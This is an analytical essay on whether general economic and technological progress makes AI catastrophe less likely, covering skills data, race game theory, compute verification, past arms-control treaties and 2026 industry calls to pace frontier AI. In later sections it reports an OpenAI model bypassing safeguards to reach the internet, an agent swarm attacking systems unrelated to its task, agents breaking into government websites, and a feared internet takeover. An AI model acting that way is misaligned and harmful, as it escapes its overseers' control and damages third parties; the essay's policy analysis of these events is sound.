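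Literacy fell sharply in some countries, by 23 points in South Korea and 28 in Lithuania, according to the OECD's *Survey of Adult Skills 2023 Insights and Interpretations* (2024), although both grew richer over the period. It fell by 12 points in the United States. Singapore gained 17 points in numeracy but lost 3 in literacy. Migration and ageing change who takes part, so a lower average does not mean that the same people now read less well. Still, the share of adults using the internet rose from 76% to 93% between 2012 and 2023, so the results are some evidence against the view that better tools improve thinking by themselves.

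In most of these countries, the weakest tenth of adults did worse in 2023 than in the first round, while the strongest tenth did better. AI developers recruit mainly from the strongest group, but voters come from every group. If the gap keeps widening, general progress could increase the skill available to build AI without improving the public judgement that is supposed to keep it safe. That would be close to the selective improvement that Tomasik feared.

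### Are richer publics more worried about AI?

The argument also assumes that better reasoning makes people notice the danger. Public opinion offers a rough test of this. *How People Around the World View AI* (Pew Research Center, 2025) reports a survey of 25 countries in which a median of 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share was about half in the United States and Italy but only 16% in South Korea, which is also rich. Adults in Brazil, a much poorer country, were almost as concerned as those in the United States. Adults in richer countries had generally heard more about AI, so wealth may make people more aware of it, but wealth evidently does not determine how they feel about it.

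Even if worry about AI always rose with wealth, that would not show that richer people judge AI better. Pew's question groups people who fear losing a job with people who fear human extinction. Someone may also worry for a bad reason, such as a film about killer robots, and support a rule that does nothing about the systems most likely to cause harm. After the Fukushima accident, fear of nuclear power led Germany to close reactors that could have replaced some of its coal plants. People sincerely feared a real danger, but their fear was not based on comparing the risks of nuclear power with those of coal.

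If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will spread slowly and that ordinary defences can handle it, a public that reasoned better would worry less about sudden catastrophe and more about poorly protected hospitals. Better reasoning would still help, because people who judge well will put their effort into whichever danger turns out to be real. But we can't measure how well a society reasons by counting how many people agree with Yudkowsky.

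A person who recognises the danger may still not act on it. Founders of both OpenAI and Anthropic took the dangers of advanced AI seriously, but thought it better to develop the technology more carefully themselves than to leave it to others. Some people who accept the risk therefore work to bring AI closer. Tomasik also concedes that lobbyists, donors and poll ratings constrain political leaders, whatever they privately believe. Public understanding can change those constraints by making caution popular, though restraint usually requires rivals to hold back too.

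### AI as a tool for thought

AI now affects how people reason, and experiments show that it can help them reason better. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand recruited 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and the evidence for it, then had a three-round conversation with an AI model that answered those particular points. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still present two months later. Belief fell much less in a comparison group that talked to the AI about something else.

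Many psychologists had thought that evidence could do little to change such people's minds, because their beliefs satisfy some emotional need. The experiment suggests that many believers had never met someone with the patience and knowledge to answer their specific claims. AI can give millions of people such answers at little cost, which would give them a better tool for thinking. But the researchers had instructed the model to argue against false beliefs, and other people could instruct it differently. A developer could use the same method to try to convince voters that its systems are safe, and a hostile group could use it to make a sound warning look like a hoax.

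General technological progress makes computing cheaper, which makes it easier both to answer people's doubts and to exploit them. Sound reasoning habits may matter more as persuasion improves, but the Costello experiment did not test whether people had acquired any. It measured whether they gave up a particular belief, which people can do without getting better at spotting other errors.

### Raising intelligence directly

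If schooling adds only a few IQ points a year and does not reliably improve judgement, biological methods might do more. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Shulman and Bostrom estimated that choosing the most promising of ten embryos could raise IQ by up to about 11 or 12 points, assuming scientists could predict intelligence from genes much better than they could at the time. Any benefit to society would come only after the children grew up.

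In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered how making people more intelligent would affect AI risk. Cleverer people would speed up almost everything, including AI. If they sped up everything equally, the main benefit would be less time exposed to state risks. But he suspected that intelligence would help more with controlling AI than with building it. Developers can often make AI more capable by trial and error or with better hardware, but people may have only one chance to control a superintelligent system, so they have to foresee problems. He expected extra intelligence to matter most for work that requires such foresight.

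Some of the people most worried about AI now favour making humans more intelligent. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) called for an international halt to advanced AI development, and saw enhancing human intelligence as one of the few promising ways forward after a halt. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher, has surveyed possible methods, including gene editing and brain implants. These advocates think controlling superintelligence may be too hard for people of present ability.

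One objection is that smarter people would also build AI faster. Tomasik notes that Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, had listed arguments on both sides. Yudkowsky used this objection against economic growth in 2013, saying that more geniuses would also work on unsafe AI. His later position is consistent with this if a halt comes first, because the enhanced researchers could then work on safety without helping AI companies finish sooner. Without a halt, the companies could hire them, and would probably pay better than a safety institute.

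Bostrom's argument for enhancement without a halt therefore depends on how much more safety research gains from extra intelligence than AI development does. Christiano's objection to Yudkowsky applies here too, since Bostrom's conclusion assumes a particular view of what makes AI safety hard. If safety research, like AI development, advances mainly by trial and error, as the automated experiments of 2026 suggest it can for some problems, extra intelligence gives it less of an advantage.

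Enhancement could also raise intelligence without raising the general standard of reasoning. Yudkowsky used Nobel laureates as examples because they were far cleverer than most people and still, in his view, lacked basic habits of clear thought. A generation with much higher test scores might understand AI better than its parents did and still excuse the same bad arguments from colleagues.

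## Whether progress makes agreement to restrain AI more likely

Two developers can both understand the dangers of AI and still race each other. Each may want to slow down, but a developer that slows down alone could lose to a less careful rival and leave the world no safer. Sound reasoning alone doesn't solve this problem, because each developer also has to judge what the other will do.

### A race between two developers

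Suppose two companies must each decide whether to wait for better safety methods or go ahead with a powerful AI system. A company that gets the whole market gains 100, and companies that share it gain 50 each. Each company loses 100 if there is a catastrophe, whoever causes it. The chance of a catastrophe is zero if both wait, 30% if one goes ahead, and 40% if both do.

A company that goes ahead alone has a 70% chance of gaining 100 and a 30% chance of losing 100, so its average payoff is 40. Its rival gains nothing if all goes well and has the same 30% chance of losing 100, so its average payoff is −30. The same calculation for the other cases gives these average payoffs for one company.

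| | Rival waits | Rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 50 | −30 |
| Go ahead | 40 | −10 |

Both companies prefer joint restraint. But a company that expects its rival to go ahead does better by going ahead too, since it gets −10 instead of −30. If p is the chance that the rival waits, waiting is worth 50p − 30(1 − p) and going ahead is worth 40p − 10(1 − p). Waiting is better only when p is above two thirds, so a company that is 60% sure of its rival's restraint will go ahead. Game theorists call this an assurance game.

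A larger perceived danger makes restraint easier. If both chances of catastrophe were ten percentage points higher, each company would wait as long as it thought its rival had more than a one in three chance of waiting. If they were ten points lower, going ahead alone would be worth 60, and the companies would face the better-known prisoner's dilemma, in which each would go ahead even if it were certain that the other would wait.

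Penalties can solve either game. In the original example, a penalty of 20 for going ahead makes waiting at least as good as going ahead, whatever the rival does. If inspectors catch only half the violations, the penalty has to be 40.

Verification helps even when nobody can punish a violation. Suppose each company sees immediately when the other breaks the agreement and can follow before it falls behind. Breaking the agreement then leads to a race worth −10 instead of a monopoly worth 40, so neither company has a reason to do it. This works only if the warning comes early, because discovering the rival's system after it is finished is too late.

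Restraint is also harder with more companies. In the example, one rival that is 90% likely to wait is trustworthy enough. With four such rivals deciding independently, the chance that all of them wait is 66%, just under the two thirds needed (assuming one company going ahead has the same effects as before). More companies also mean more chances for an honest mistake. If each has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that its system is safe, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 14% with three companies and 40% with ten. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, because the most optimistic company decides for everyone.

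### What growth and better instruments can supply

In an economy that isn't growing, one group can get richer only if another gets poorer. Growth lets both gain, which should make bargains easier. The economist Benjamin Friedman argued in *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005) that people become more tolerant and more committed to democracy when their living standards are rising. Growth also gives countries more trade to lose, so each can threaten a larger penalty if another breaks a promise.

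A richer company may also care less about winning. If it valued having the whole market at 80 instead of 100, it would wait once it was 45% sure its rival would wait too. This resembles Currie's result that participants in an AI race may grow rich enough to stop. But growth also makes the market larger. If both market prizes in the example doubled and the cost of a catastrophe stayed the same, going ahead would become the better choice whatever the rival did. Wealth therefore makes restraint easier only if the value developers place on what they could lose grows at least as fast as the value they place on winning.

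A government that fears its rival wants to be the stronger of the two, however rich both become, and only one of them can be. The United States and China are both far richer than they were in 2000, yet they compete more fiercely. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called a continued American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese AI models, just after praising an agreement with China.

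Technology has a better record of making agreements checkable. In 1955 the Soviet Union rejected an American proposal that each country let the other photograph it from the air. From 1960 American satellites took such photographs without permission. In their first agreements to limit nuclear missiles and missile defences, signed in 1972, the two countries promised not to interfere with each other's "national technical means" of verification, which mainly meant satellites. The governments had built those satellites to spy and choose targets, and the rockets and cameras came from much broader engineering progress.

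Both sides could use satellites to count missile silos, but not the warheads inside each missile. They then put more warheads on the missiles they were allowed to keep, so the competition shifted to weapons they could not count.

The largest AI models need data centres that use as much electricity as a city. Satellites can find those data centres, but can't tell whether the computers inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Yonadav Shavit, in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), proposed a way to check. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the network they are training, and the company would keep enough records to reproduce each training run. Inspectors would choose some chips at random, collect their snapshots, and rerun short stretches of training to see whether the snapshots match a run the company has declared. Governments would also track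 chip sales so that nobody could build up a large secret stock.

Inspectors wouldn't need to examine every chip, because a large secret run would occupy many of them for a long time. If a company used a tenth of its chips for such a run, a random check of 30 chips would find at least one of them about 96% of the time. But the scheme needs chips that can record snapshots in a way their owner can't falsify, and companies would have to trust inspectors with some commercial secrets. Better algorithms, which satellites can't detect, would also reduce the number of chips a secret run needed.

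People can do some of the checking without new technology. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with nearly the same access as employees, as bank supervisors sometimes do inside banks (Amodei, 2026). He considers this the key step in making promises to slow down verifiable. The arrangement works best where one government can insist on access, and a Chinese military laboratory is unlikely to admit American evaluators.

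### More people able to build it

The same progress makes dangerous AI cheaper, which brings more participants into the race. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of using a model that scored about as well as GPT-3.5 on a standard test of knowledge fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. GPT-3.5 was the model behind the first version of ChatGPT.

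Building a model of fixed ability is also getting cheaper. If chip prices stayed the same and algorithms improved at the rates given in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a training run that costs $100 million today would fall in cost as follows.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | $50 million | $25 million | $12.5 million |
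| 6 times | $17 million | $2.8 million | $0.5 million |

Cheaper chips would lower these figures further. But a small laboratory might not get the full saving if Gundlach and colleagues are right that the largest algorithmic gains favour developers with more computing power. A developer with little money can sometimes download a model instead of training one. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2025 that the best downloadable models were on average about three months behind the best closed ones.

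The leading companies are also close together. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei wrote in November that American frontier laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If the American companies paused for 90 days while Chinese developers continued at full speed, they would lose a quarter to a half of that lead.

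The largest models need far more computing power each year, so fewer organisations may be able to afford the next leading model, even as cheaper AI lets more organisations copy the last one. If only the most advanced systems are dangerous, a few companies and governments could reduce the risk by agreeing among themselves to restrain AI. If the danger begins at a fixed level of ability, such as being able to guide an amateur through making a pathogen, more people would have to join the agreement with each year of progress.

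American lawmakers already face a version of this problem. Amodei wants new rules to apply only to frontier companies. David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's council on science and technology, calls his plan "regulatory capture" because large companies can absorb the fixed costs of audits and small ones can't. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports this objection and adds that safety advocates have also long worried about small models, especially those that users can download and alter. Exempting small developers addresses Sacks's objection about cost but not the danger from small models, and as costs fall, the exemption covers more capable systems each year.

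Physical bottlenecks may keep the number of participants down for longer. Because TSMC makes almost all advanced chips, governments can restrict who buys them. The United States tightened its restrictions again on 16 November 2026, this time on Chinese customers who use advanced chips remotely. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The policy may slow China down, but it also antagonises a government whose cooperation a wider agreement would need. It also gives China a reason to build its own chip industry, which would end the bottleneck.

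### Four earlier attempts at restraint

Governments and scientists have tried to restrain dangerous technologies before. In 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later, 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which limits the chemicals that destroy ozone, and every other member of the United Nations has since joined. A few companies made most of these chemicals and could develop substitutes. Members restricted trade with countries that hadn't joined, and richer members later paid some of the poorer members' costs.

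Scientists could also detect serious violations by measuring the air, without entering a factory. In 2018 they reported that emissions of CFC-11, one of the banned gases, had been rising for several years. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again.

Under the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, countries promised not to develop or stockpile biological weapons, but they created no inspectorate. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's sponsors, secretly expanded its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme existed. Outsiders had found the violation hard to prove because much of the same equipment can make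 both vaccines and weapons. The Soviet Union cheated even though it already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them in return for help with nuclear power and a promise from the five recognised nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. Inspectors can account for uranium and plutonium because producing enough of either for a bomb takes specialised plants. Many countries could also rely on a nuclear-armed ally. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but only nine have it today. But India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

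Technological progress has both helped to enforce this treaty and weakened it. Gas centrifuges enrich uranium using far less power and space than the older plants, which makes them easier to hide. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

Human germline editing means altering the genes of an embryo, egg or sperm so that a child inherits the change. Dozens of countries forbid clinics to do this, and scientific bodies advise against it, but no worldwide treaty covers it and nobody routinely inspects for it. Most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos tested instead. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. Nobody has announced another such birth outside his work,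 but in 2025 new American companies began raising money to research embryo editing.

| Case | Who agreed | What made checking possible | Was there a substitute? | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Eventually all UN members | Few producers; measurements of the air | Yes, other chemicals | Mostly, with one large violation that scientists detected |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Most countries | Very little | Yes, nuclear and other weapons | No, the Soviet Union cheated for years |
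| Nuclear non-proliferation | Nearly all countries, but not India, Israel or Pakistan | Inspectors; large plants and scarce materials | Often, an ally's protection and civil nuclear power | Mostly, with important exceptions |
| Limits on germline editing | Many national governments and scientific bodies, without a global treaty | Almost nothing beyond disclosure | Usually, embryo testing | So far, apart from one known scientist |

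The comparison fits the race model reasonably well. The Biological Weapons Convention had almost no checks on compliance, and the Soviet Union, which had a military rival, secretly violated it for years. Limits on germline editing have almost no checks either, but a clinic gains little from being first and may lose its licence. AI research, like biological weapons research, can be hidden and uses equipment that also has good uses, but like nuclear weapons, AI depends on scarce equipment. Governments might accept existing AI as a partial substitute for more powerful systems, but a company that hopes for superintelligence probably won't.

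These four cases show that restraint sometimes lasts and that signatures alone don't secure it, but they are too few to show how often it lasts. Even if all four agreements had held, four agreements that each had only an even chance of holding would all hold one time in 16. Historians also chose to study these cases because something notable happened, and the cases differ in too many ways for anyone to isolate the effect of wealth.

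### The year AI companies asked for limits

In February 2026 Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company now said it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This corresponds to the case in the example where a company no longer expects its rival to wait.

Employees then tried to change what the companies expected of one another. At least 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the joint statement that Clark reprinted. They said that the world lacked the technical and political tools to deliberately slow AI development across the whole frontier, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed partly to establish common knowledge that coordination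 might be needed. Common knowledge matters in an assurance game because each company needs to know that its rival wants restraint, and that the rival knows it wants restraint too. But the employees could not commit their companies to restraint.

On 12 September Amodei published his first essay on pacing. He wanted outside evaluators placed in every frontier company, then limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments such as China's. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that within nine hours the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed slower development.

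The rivals still had reasons to race after agreeing on the aim. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit, and resistance from President Trump among the obstacles. Anthropic and OpenAI had both been heading for potentially record-breaking stock market listings, though OpenAI said it would not go public in 2026 while its safety work continued. Competition law is another obstacle, because rivals who agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* says Amodei therefore suggested limited exemptions for cooperation on safety.

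OpenAI also paused on its own in September. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that the company stopped training and evaluating most of its capable models after one of them bypassed safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November, its leaders said the pause had put the company at a competitive disadvantage and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether its rivals will match them. OpenAI accepted the worst position in the example, at least for a while. A company might do that out of conscience, or because it fears the damage from another accident more than the lost time.

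On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duties (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies promised to monitor their models, have an internal team and an outside auditor check the monitoring, and have a board committee oversee the results. But according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, they didn't agree on a common auditor or testing method. A company that doubts its rival can't learn much from an audit if the rival chose the auditor and the test. The accord also has no penalty for a company that breaks its promises.

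The American and Chinese governments also took a step towards coordination that month. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements of a regular dialogue on AI's benefits and risks and a channel for reporting AI incidents. In November Bessent said the two governments also expected to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). An incident channel can prevent one side from mistaking a runaway system for a deliberate attack, but it can't show either side whether the other is secretly training a more powerful model.

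When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control. Trump agreed people needed to be careful, but Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that he rejected any "globalist" regulation. Bessent said afterwards that both leaders had agreed a human must be involved in any major military operation. That promise is narrower than a limit on how capable AI becomes, and neither government described a way to verify it.

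### What followed the September essay

Eleven weeks after the September essay, the United States had passed no new law on the subject, Ya Libnan reports. On 30 November the companies renewed their appeal. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that halting AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. He proposed a law that would include risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, and limits on how fast AI could improve itself and how fast frontier AI could advance overall. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he no longer thought voluntary rules were enough, because a single company that ignored them could endanger the public. He compared mandatory rules for AI with those for aircraft and medicines.

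OpenAI's leaders suggested shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, under which companies would prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker. Going by the example, someone who prefers joint restraint but does not yet expect it would likewise support a pact while continuing to release models.

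Anthropic slowed down somewhat. It postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and paused general releases of new frontier models. It also promised, as an experiment, that for the first 14 days after training a new frontier model, it would not use that model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

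The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks a 14-day wait between AI generations is hopelessly short. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that AI goes through six more generations once it begins rapid self-improvement. Six 14-day waits would then add only 12 weeks, while six 90-day waits would add nearly a year and a half, close to the extra year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. But if one company adopted the longer wait alone, rivals only a few months behind would overtake it.

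Amodei hopes good practices will spread anyway. He says that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies become more interested in the practice, and he calls this a "race to the top". Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is also racing towards superintelligence, which encourages others to do the same. Copying a rival's long delay is much harder to justify to investors than copying an inexpensive safety practice that helps with hiring.

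### Incidents, knowledge and wealth

Amodei gave two reasons for his change of position in September, and neither has much to do with people becoming richer. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their assigned task. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

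The timing also makes wealth an unlikely explanation. In February, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause. Seven months later it called for the industry to slow down, though the world was barely richer. Some researchers had called for a pause in 2023, but the companies did not pause. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense then, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous systems. Since 2023, the world economy has grown by roughly a tenth, while AI has changed far more.

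Incidents seem to explain some decisions much better than others. OpenAI paused right after a model escaped its restrictions. Companies signed the White House accord, which commits them to stop their models from hacking systems in unintended ways, soon after several of them had disclosed such cases. Veja reports that AI agents' break-ins on Australian and American government websites had also drawn attention to the issue before the Shenzhen meeting. But people close to the technology also acted partly on what they expected it to do next. *Pacing the Frontier* gave automated AI research as its reason, and Amodei said that no security incident had prompted Anthropic's November delay.

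These are the participants' own explanations, and they may leave out less flattering motives. The companies may be seeking regulatory capture, as Sacks charges, or the leading ones may want a slower race so they can keep their lead while spending less. But either motive could have existed in February, so neither easily explains why several rivals changed their stance within a few months.

General progress may have helped indirectly, by providing the money that paid for safety researchers and the means for investigators to reconstruct what the agents had done. Similarly, scientists found the ozone hole, which nobody could see, because they had kept an instrument running in Antarctica for decades and knew enough chemistry to explain the readings. The United States and a few other countries had restricted ozone-depleting chemicals in aerosol sprays in the 1970s because of chemists' predictions,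 but worldwide limits came only after the damage appeared. AI developers' first warnings have come from failures that did little harm, but a more capable system might cause serious harm without smaller failures first.

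## The case that the mix of technologies matters more than overall speed

A minor AI failure is a useful warning only if people can fix the fault before a more capable system arrives. They are more likely to do so if safety research, protective technology and the institutions that use them advance quickly relative to AI. Christiano, Ord and Bostrom all think this relative speed deserves more attention than the overall speed of technological progress.

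### Christiano's argument from the distant future

In his 2014 essay on progress and prosperity, Christiano argued that progress has gone together with better lives because better technology improves life at the time and helps people invent the next technology. He thought this explained the historical record well enough that the record gives no reason to expect other benefits from progress.

This mechanism can't improve the distant future, because physical limits must eventually bring progress almost to a halt, as Daniel later argued against Crawford. People born after that will have much the same technology whether their ancestors reached it early or late. If the world of 1800 had suddenly become the world of 1900, the nineteenth century would have been far more pleasant, but in the long run the same things would have happened 100 years sooner.

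Christiano thinks nearly all the dangers that could permanently change humanity's course are man-made. Progress makes people better at solving these dangers, but it also brings them forward at almost the same rate. Suppose a society is due to invent an easily made pathogen in ten years and a vaccine against it in 12. If everything moves twice as fast, the pathogen still comes first, though the gap shrinks from two years to one. Speeding up only the vaccine could make it arrive first.

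Christiano considered changes in the relative speed of different kinds of progress about ten times as important as progress in general. He thought faster AI development would greatly benefit people alive now, but that it was probably more valuable to understand where AI was heading. He also preferred improving how people make decisions to automating their work.

He accepted that the benefits of progress dominate for anyone who cares mainly about the next 100 years, or perhaps even 500, and he disliked being on the anti-progress side of arguments. He also allowed that progress might have a modest long-run benefit, which fits the tiny positive effect he had attributed to growth in his exchange with Yudkowsky.

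### Is speed easier to change than direction?

One reader replied that the timing of some threats, such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and perhaps visiting aliens, doesn't depend on technological progress, and that a more advanced society would have a better chance of surviving them. The reader also thought people know how to speed up progress but saw no reliable way to change its direction or to tell whether the new direction is better.

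Christiano put the chance of catastrophe from these outside threats below 0.01% a year. The reader thought even 0.01% was a lot, because over 1,000 years it adds up to a chance of almost 10%. Christiano answered that faster progress removes only the risk from the years it saves. If society will be safe from asteroids once it reaches a certain level of technology, getting there a year sooner removes one year of risk, at most 0.01 percentage points, whether that level is 50 years away or 1,000.

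Speeding up all progress by 1% for one year puts society a hundredth of a year ahead, so it removes at most 0.0001 percentage points of risk. Cutting this year's risk from the same threats by 1% would achieve as much. Christiano expected cutting the risk to be much cheaper, because the world spends so much less on reducing these threats than on progress.

Governments have changed the direction of technological progress at least once. *Differential technology development*, a paper on innovation policy by Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues, cites low-emission technology as an example. Subsidies in Germany and elsewhere created a market for solar panels while they were still expensive, and manufacturers cut prices by roughly 90% during the 2010s. But governments knew which harm they wanted to reduce and could measure emissions, whereas nobody has a comparable measure of how much a research project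 changes the risk from AI.

### Ord's question about the end date

Unlike Christiano's argument, Ord's argument about fixed and movable end dates, in his 2024 essay for Forethought, doesn't depend on progress eventually levelling off. In the invented example below, life gets better every year and humanity has five years left. The numbers show how good each year is, with and without a one-year advance in all progress.

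| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress as expected | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 150 |
| One year ahead, fixed end | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 200 |
| One year ahead, end moves too | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 0 | 140 |

If the date of humanity's end is fixed, humanity gives up a year worth 10 and gains one worth 60. If progress also makes the end come a year earlier, humanity loses the year worth 10 and gains nothing. Ord compares this second case to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving, where the listener gets to the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song.

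Neither case changes whether humanity eventually ends, so Ord's argument concerns the value of progress more than the probability of an AI catastrophe. It shows that progress could have improved every generation's life so far and that speeding it up could still be bad. He thinks economists have overlooked this because they usually model progress as continuing forever, so there is always a better year to bring forward. He compares such models to a Ponzi scheme, because each year's gain is taken from the following year and there is never a last year to bear the loss.

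Getting ahead can be worthwhile on average even if the end date probably isn't fixed. In the example, getting a year ahead gains 50 if the end date is fixed and loses 10 if it moves, so it is worthwhile on average if the chance of a fixed end date is above one in six. If the final years were ten times as good as the present, a chance above one in ten would be enough. Ord considers this a promising way to defend progress.

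*A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* develops this defence by arguing that a civilisation that destroys itself probably does so early, while it is still confined to one planet and badly governed. Civilisations that last until an outside event ends them would therefore contain most of the value, and people should act as if they live in one. The essay also gives a counterexample in which self-destruction is 15 times as likely but a lasting civilisation is only ten times as valuable, so slowing down would be better.

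That comparison uses the total value of each civilisation, but getting a year ahead changes only one year in each. At odds of 15 to one, hurrying is worthwhile if the last year of the lasting civilisation is more than 16 times as good as the present year. That might easily be true if the civilisation spread across many planets, but it might not be if it stayed on Earth.

Another reply is that humanity might never reach the better years. A commenter on Ord's essay showed that his result also holds when progress is partly random, as long as society is nearly certain to reach the next stage. If society might die out first, skipping a dangerous period can be worth losing the value of those years. For example, if the rest of the future is worth 1,000 times as much as the present year, skipping this year is worthwhile when it carries more than a 0.1% chance of extinction, which is about the yearly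 risk that Trammell and Aschenbrenner use. But this argument works only for state risk, because society would still face any danger that comes from building the next technology.

Another reader thought factory farming might make the present years worse than nothing, so that skipping one would be a gain even if the end came sooner. Ord agreed that this could be correct, but said it was very different from the usual case for progress. For anyone who couldn't close the gap in the argument, he suggested advancing some kinds of progress relative to others. If advancing everything is bad and advancing some parts is good, advancing the remaining parts must be even worse than advancing everything. He suspected that moral and institutional progress might be good to advance, and much of science, technology and economic growth bad.

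### An illustration of relative speed

Nobody can move science, the economy and moral norms all forward by exactly a year. Any real policy helps some fields more than others, so what matters is which ones. In another invented example, advanced AI is due in 20 years, by which time society would have done 20 years' worth of preparation, including safety research, laws and defences. If a general speed-up makes AI progress 5% faster, AI arrives in 20/1.05 years, or about 19.05.

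| Speed-up of AI | Speed-up of preparation | AI arrives after | Preparation done by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 19.05 years | 19.43 years' worth |
| 5% | 5% | 19.05 years | 20 years' worth |
| 5% | 8% | 19.05 years | 20.57 years' worth |
| 1% | 2% | 19.80 years | 20.20 years' worth |

Only the relative effect on AI and preparation matters here, so speeding up both equally, as in the second row, leaves society exactly as well prepared as before. Speeding up preparation by 3% without speeding up AI would add 0.6 years' worth of preparation, slightly more than the first speed-up in the table removes.

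The example assumes that all preparation can speed up. If half of it can't be sped up, as Yudkowsky believed of much safety research, the other half would need to go 10% faster to keep up with AI that goes 5% faster. Preparation may also get harder as a technology spreads. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), a theoretical study of how quickly to scale up a technology whose harms are uncertain, allows for harms that become harder to repair at large scale. In that case, a year of preparation before AI is widely used is worth more than a year afterwards.

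Overall speed also matters if existing systems are dangerous. Gan tests a rule that slows a company's AI development whenever the risk would rise above a ceiling. If safety research is only a quarter as productive as he assumes, the rule makes a catastrophe about 20 percentage points more likely than full speed would. The company has to slow down so much that the monthly risk, though lower, lasts long enough to add up to a higher total. This result depends partly on how he calibrates the model.

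### From differential development to defensive acceleration

Bostrom introduced differential technological development in 2002 and gave it its best-known form in *Superintelligence*. He argued that people can influence which inventions come first, even if someone will eventually invent whatever is possible. This was his answer to the objection that such inevitability makes restraint futile. For example, he thought superintelligence could reduce the dangers of advanced nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safe. That is a reason to want superintelligence first, though he recognised other reasons for wanting it later.

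Sandbrink and colleagues turned Bostrom's idea into advice for governments and other funders. They propose changing the relative timing of technologies so that some reduce the risks of others. A funder could support a method that makes a dangerous technology safer, a defence against it, or a less dangerous substitute. To do this, funders would have to predict what a technology will do and change when it arrives, and the researchers conclude that both are sometimes possible. They first called the idea a principle of responsible innovation, but a later version called it only a consideration for innovation governance.

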